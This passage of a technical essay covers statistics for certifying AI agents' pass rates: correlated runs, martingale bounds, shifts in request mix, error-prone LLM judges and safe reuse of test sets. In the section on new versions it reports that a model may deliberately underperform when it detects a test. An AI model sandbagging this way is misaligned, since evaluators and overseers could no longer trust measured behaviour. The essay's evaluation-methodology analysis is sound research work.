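The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how far the task determines the result. It is the share of the variance in pass/fail results that comes from differences between tasks, and it runs from 0, when all tasks are equally hard, to 1 in the extreme case above. Two runs on the same task have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). With r runs per task, adding up these covariances multiplies the variance of the observed pass rate by the design effect:

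design effect = 1 + (r − 1)ρ

The effective number of runs is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With r = 10 runs per task and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent runs. Repeating each task more times would hardly help, because the effective number for 20 tasks can't exceed 20/0.5 = 40. At this correlation, the rule that requires 179 passes certifies a borderline agent in roughly a quarter of tests.

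Measured correlations vary widely. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studied errors in the notes an agent keeps for itself, had ten runs on each of 36 facts. With ten repeats per task, their correlations would have these effects on a test of 200 runs:

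| Test | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in an agent's notes | 0.077 | 1.69 | 118 |
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA level | 0.304 | 3.74 | 54 |
| GPT-5 with search, easiest GAIA level | 0.774 | 7.97 | 25 |

Mustahsan and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.75 or more between runs on the same task as good reliability, because the agent then behaves consistently on each task. But a high correlation makes repeated runs less useful for certifying the pass rate on new tasks. Their formula for the standard error treats all runs as independent. They also ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning, 64 times each. At a correlation of 0.5, near the low end of what they measured there, those 3,200 runs give only as much information as about 98 independent runs, and the formula gives a standard error almost six times too small.

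Elsewhere, the same paper correctly separates the two sources of variance and recommends more tasks with fewer repeats. For a budget of 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, its calculation gives a standard error 68% lower for 100 tasks with 4 runs each than for 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Running 400 tasks once each would lower the standard error further.

The effective number is useful for planning, but putting 36 runs into the Clopper–Pearson formula does not give a guarantee, because the tester has to estimate ρ from the same few tasks and the number of passes no longer follows a binomial distribution. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* calls the design effect "a rule of thumb" and relies on resampling whole facts instead. The tester can get a rigorous bound by treating each task's average as one observation. If the tester drew the tasks at random,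 the 20 averages are independent scores between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 20. The slack at α = 0.05 is 0.274, so an observed rate of 0.90 gives a lower limit of 0.626, compared with 0.667 from the Chernoff bound. To reduce the Hoeffding slack to 0.05, the tester needs 600 tasks, however many times the agent attempts each one.

None of this is necessary if the claim covers only the 20 tasks in the test, because then only the variation between repeats matters. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, reports an interval that reflects only this variation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made three runs on each of 26 tasks, and resampling the runs while keeping the tasks fixed gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score.

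### Runs that affect their neighbors

Runs on different tasks can also be correlated, for example when an overloaded server causes several consecutive runs to time out. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, where each run is a "mission" that several agents carry out together. For 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, they measured how strongly each mission's result correlated with results up to ten missions earlier. The largest design effect was 1.148.

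They then assumed a design effect of 1.5, which reduces the effective number of missions to two-thirds, and recalculated their certified lower limits. The largest fall was 2.69 percentage points, from 0.4116 to 0.3847, in a group of 717 missions. With 6,000 missions, the limits fell by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The refund agent would keep its certificate with a design effect of 1.148 but lose it with one of 1.5. A design effect of 1.148 reduces 180 passes in 200 runs to the equivalent of about 157 in 174, which a borderline agent achieves about 3% of the time. A design effect of 1.5 reduces them to the equivalent of 120 in 133, which a borderline agent achieves 5.3% of the time, just over the limit.

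The experiment is reassuring only about short-range dependence. It lasted about four hours on one day, so it could not detect week-to-week changes. Its missions also came from only six task generators, so a claim about new kinds of work would rest on those six.

### Steps within a run

An agent's steps are never independent, because each one depends on what the agent has already done. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) argue that standard statistical guarantees don't apply to agents because of this dependence and because identical instructions can lead to different plans. Their position paper proposes three layers of safety checks: whether a plan follows the user's intent and the rules, whether the agent may act under current conditions, and whether the physical execution is safe. The overall guarantee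 combines the three layers' success probabilities, which have to be estimated.

To certify a pass rate, the evaluator treats each complete run as one unit and gives it one score. Hoeffding's proof places no condition on how the agent arrived at that score, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as one run's result doesn't affect another's. The agent may also produce different plans from identical instructions and still count as fixed, because a fixed agent can choose its plans at random, just as a fixed coin can land on either side.

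The same approach works for the three layers. A tester can run the complete system many times and count the runs in which all three checks succeed. This count bounds the overall success probability without combining separate estimates. To estimate how often the second check succeeds when the first does, the tester can use only the runs in which the first succeeded.

The objection does apply to claims about individual steps, such as "99% of tool calls are correct", when the evidence comes from a few long traces. It also applies when runs don't start fresh. If the refund agent remembers earlier customers, or if one run changes the records that the next run reads, the runs are dependent. Resetting the memory and the records before every run removes this dependence. But if the company will deploy the agent with its memory on, the reset means that the tested agent differs from the deployed one.

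Bensalem and colleagues suggest martingale bounds as a partial remedy for dependence. A martingale is a sequence of fair bets, in which the expected gain on the next bet is zero whatever has happened so far.

### What Azuma–Hoeffding certifies

The best-known martingale bound is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Let cᵢ be the probability that run i passes, given everything that happened in the earlier runs, and let c̄ be the average of these conditional pass rates over the test. Then, for a fixed number of runs,

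P(p̂ − c̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The right side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, and so is most of the proof. Hoeffding's proof uses independence only to split the expected value of a product into a product of expected values. Without independence, the proof handles one run at a time, starting with the last. Given the earlier results, rₙ − cₙ has expected value 0 and lies in an interval of width 1, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of its factor by exp(s²/8). This bound holds whatever the earlier results were, so the proof can replace the factor with exp(s²/8) and repeat the argument for run n − 1.

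The tester can therefore use the same slack as for independent runs. With 900 passes in 1,000 dependent runs, the lower limit is still 0.861 at 95% confidence, but it now applies to the average conditional pass rate during the test. That average can differ greatly from the rate on another day. Suppose a fault in the payment system makes every run fail on some days, and every run passes on the others. If the test takes place on a day without the fault, the agent passes all 1,000 runs. The certificate's high lower limit is correct for that day, but it gives no information about how often the fault occurs.

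For the same reason, the inequality does not solve the problem of 20 tasks with ten runs each. Once the tester has chosen a task, the conditional pass rate is the agent's rate on that task, so the certificate covers only the average over those 20 tasks. An average can also hide a recent decline, like the ticket agent's. The betting certificate also allows dependence between runs, but it shows only that the conditional rate was at or above the threshold on at least one run.

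Zhang and Kang's *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* proposes a different method for dependent runs, taking a high percentile of recent risk scores and smoothing it over time. With pass/fail data, this does not estimate a failure rate. In their web-browsing test, about 9% of runs were unsafe and scored 1, while the rest scored 0, so the 95th percentile is usually 1. They report a limit of 0.106, far below what their formula would give for such scores.

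### A new version or a new mix of requests

A certificate covers one version of the agent on one distribution of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that upgrading the model invalidates their certificates and warn against software that silently carries them over to the new version. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require new estimates from fresh traces. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) notes that the measured rate in tests for harmful outputs depends on the model, the tester's prompts, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Kaur also notes that a model may deliberately underperform when it detects a test. More test runs would not reveal this difference in behavior between testing and deployment.

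An agent can stop meeting its specification because the mix of requests changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the refund agent passes 95% of simple requests and 70% of complicated ones. Its pass rate is 0.90 when 80% of requests are simple, and 0.825 when 50% are. A company can bound the drop in pass rate if it can bound how much the mix will change. The total variation distance between two mixes is the share of requests that would have to change to turn one into the other, here 30%. The pass rate can fall by at most this distance, because at worst the agent passed every request that disappeared and fails every one that replaced it. The refund agent's Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.858, so a 1% change in the mix is enough to lower the guarantee below 0.85.

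### Several environments at once

A company that expects several mixes of requests can test the agent on each one. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how many runs this takes. In their theory, an environment is a distribution of tasks, such as the refund requests from one country. The tester wants to estimate the agent's pass rate to within ε in all m environments simultaneously.

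If the m environments have nothing in common, the number of runs any method needs grows at least in proportion to m/ε². The proof gives each environment its own single task and sets the agent's pass rate on it slightly above or below one half by an independent coin toss. Results from one environment provide no information about another, so the tester needs about 1/ε² runs in each. Estimating only the worst pass rate takes as many runs, because the tester doesn't know which environment is worst.

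Overlap between environments reduces the cost. The tester can draw all tasks from one common distribution and weight each result by how much more or less likely its task is in a given environment. Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius, V, which is the variance of the weights in the worst environment when the tester chooses the best common distribution. The number of runs then grows in proportion to

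(1 + V) × ln(m/α) / ε²

For example, suppose 20 countries send the same four kinds of refund request in different proportions. If the tester draws the four kinds equally often, no weight exceeds 4, so V is at most 3 and the factor 1 + V is at most 4, compared with 20 for unrelated countries. The factor is smaller because the tester in effect measures only four pass rates and weights them differently for each country.

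Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for methods that sample from one common distribution, if no environment gives very rare tasks much more weight than that distribution does. They show that some families of environments also require the factor ln(m). Their theorems show how the number of runs grows but omit the constants, so a tester can't use them to set the size of a particular test.

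Their results show that it is hard to determine exactly how many tasks an agent gets wrong. A program that fails only on a short, unknown stretch of inputs will almost certainly pass a random test. With inputs of 40 bits, no method that makes fewer than about 137 million queries can reliably determine the number of failing inputs to within 1,000, even for fairly simple programs. A pass-rate certificate avoids this problem because it allows a small share of failures.

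### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Every bound so far also assumes that the scores are correct. Suppose a language model judges the refund runs and passes 99% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.80 then has a judged pass rate of 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.852, just above the 0.85 threshold. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.84 has a judged rate of 0.88. The exact test with 420 runs, which requires 370 passes, would wrongly certify that second agent about half the time. Adding runs makes this mistake more likely, because the judged rate is above 0.85.

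Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the threshold instead of the scores. Let g be the share of good runs that the judge passes and b the share of bad runs that it passes. An agent exactly at θ has a judged pass rate of

θ′ = b + (g − b)θ

For this judge, θ′ = 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 0.8865, so the tester should certify only agents whose judged rate is reliably above 0.8865.

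Even if the tester knows g and b exactly, the correction takes more runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 has a judged rate of 0.921, and its margin shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0345. The Hoeffding plan for α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 then needs 4,433 runs instead of 2,111.

In practice people have to label a sample of runs to estimate g and b. Feng and colleagues add this uncertainty to the required judged pass rate, which in terms of passes becomes

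θ′ + z × √(θ′(1 − θ′)/n_J + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/n_bad + θ² × g(1 − g)/n_good)

Here z is 1.645 for α = 0.05, n_J is the number of runs that only the judge has scored, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good runs in the human-labeled sample. If people label 400 runs of an agent with a pass rate of 0.90, about 40 are bad. With 10,000 judged runs and the same estimates of g and b, the requirement is about 0.9065. Those 40 bad runs account for about 80% of the variance under the square root, so scoring more runs with the judge would barely lower the requirement.

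Adding a poor judge to the human labels can lower the chance of certifying a good agent. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their method gives a better chance than the labels alone, and the example judge does not meet it. A company with 400 human labels would do slightly better to ignore this judge, however many runs it can score. To meet the condition, a judge that passes 99% of good runs would have to catch about 76% of bad ones instead of 70%. If it caught 90% of them, the 400 labels with unlimited judged runs would be worth more than 1,000 labels alone.

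Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers fit this pattern. The method kept false certificates near 5%, but it beat human labels only when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's scores to reduce the variance of the human estimate, often had more power. A method given the exact values of g and b did better than all of them.

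According to the abstract, the error is controlled in finite samples, but the theorem only bounds it by the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. A stricter method uses the fact that a judge can pass at most 100% of the good runs. If J is the judge's overall pass rate and b is its pass rate on bad runs, then p is at least (J − b)/(1 − b). The tester can insert a Clopper–Pearson lower limit for J and an upper limit for b, each with error probability α/2. If the judge passes 9,210 of 10,000 runs and 12 of the 40 known bad ones, the lower limit for p is about 0.84, so the agent can't be certified at 0.85.

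Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of each item by one model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A new version of the agent may also fail in ways that the judge overlooks more often, so b needs a new estimate whenever the agent changes.

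### When developers reuse the test

A developer who can read the failures on a test of 200 requests can fix the agent's handling of just those requests. In the extreme case, the agent stores the 200 correct answers and gets a perfect score without improving on any new request. Drawing fresh requests for the final test, as Adalat and colleagues did with their episodes, removes the problem but requires more runs each time.

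Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a way to reuse one test set safely. Their method, REUSE, applies to a system that improves itself in rounds. In each round, a language model proposes up to K modified versions, and REUSE compares each with the current version on the same fixed set of tasks. It counts only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version is no better, the chance that it is the one that passes each of these tasks is at most one half, so an exact binomial test gives a p-value.

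The language model that proposes changes never learns the scores or which tasks failed. It learns only which version, if any, the method promoted. New proposals can therefore depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions. For any given list, the next proposals are the same whatever tasks the test set contains, and an ordinary test is valid for them. REUSE divides the error allowance among all the lists that could occur. In round t after h promotions, each comparison gets

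α / [t(t + 1) × (h + 1)(h + 2) × C(t − 1, h) × K^(h+1)]

where C(t − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. The allowances add up to at most α, so by the union bound the chance of even one false promotion is at most α.

These allowances become tiny. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, a comparison in round 100 after three promotions has an allowance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. But each extra win halves the p-value, so 53 wins without a loss are enough to pass the promotion test even if it gets only half of the allowance. REUSE uses the rest to compute a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

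Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed changes for 200 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 30 times. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. With a reused test set of 2,000 examples, the results were:

| Method | Promotions per experiment | False promotions in 30 experiments | Final improvement (percentage points) |
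|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each change at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

With 10,000 examples, REUSE again made no false promotions and improved the program by 7.19 points, compared with 6.90 for Bonferroni. The lack of false promotions is consistent with the theorem. REUSE's large lead on the smaller set is harder to explain, because with K = 8 REUSE's allowance is smaller than Bonferroni's in every round after the first promotion. The theorem also permits choosing one candidate on separate development data before each test, which would reduce the number of comparisons and increase the allowance. The experiment used a prediction program, and Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and other larger systems to future work.

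The same reasoning gives a simple rule for certificates. Suppose a developer may submit up to ten versions of the refund agent to the same 200 secret requests, learns only whether each version earned a certificate, and stops at the first success. Each attempt can follow only one history (the seventh, for example, must follow six refusals), so the tester only has to divide α by ten. Each version then needs 183 passes instead of 179.
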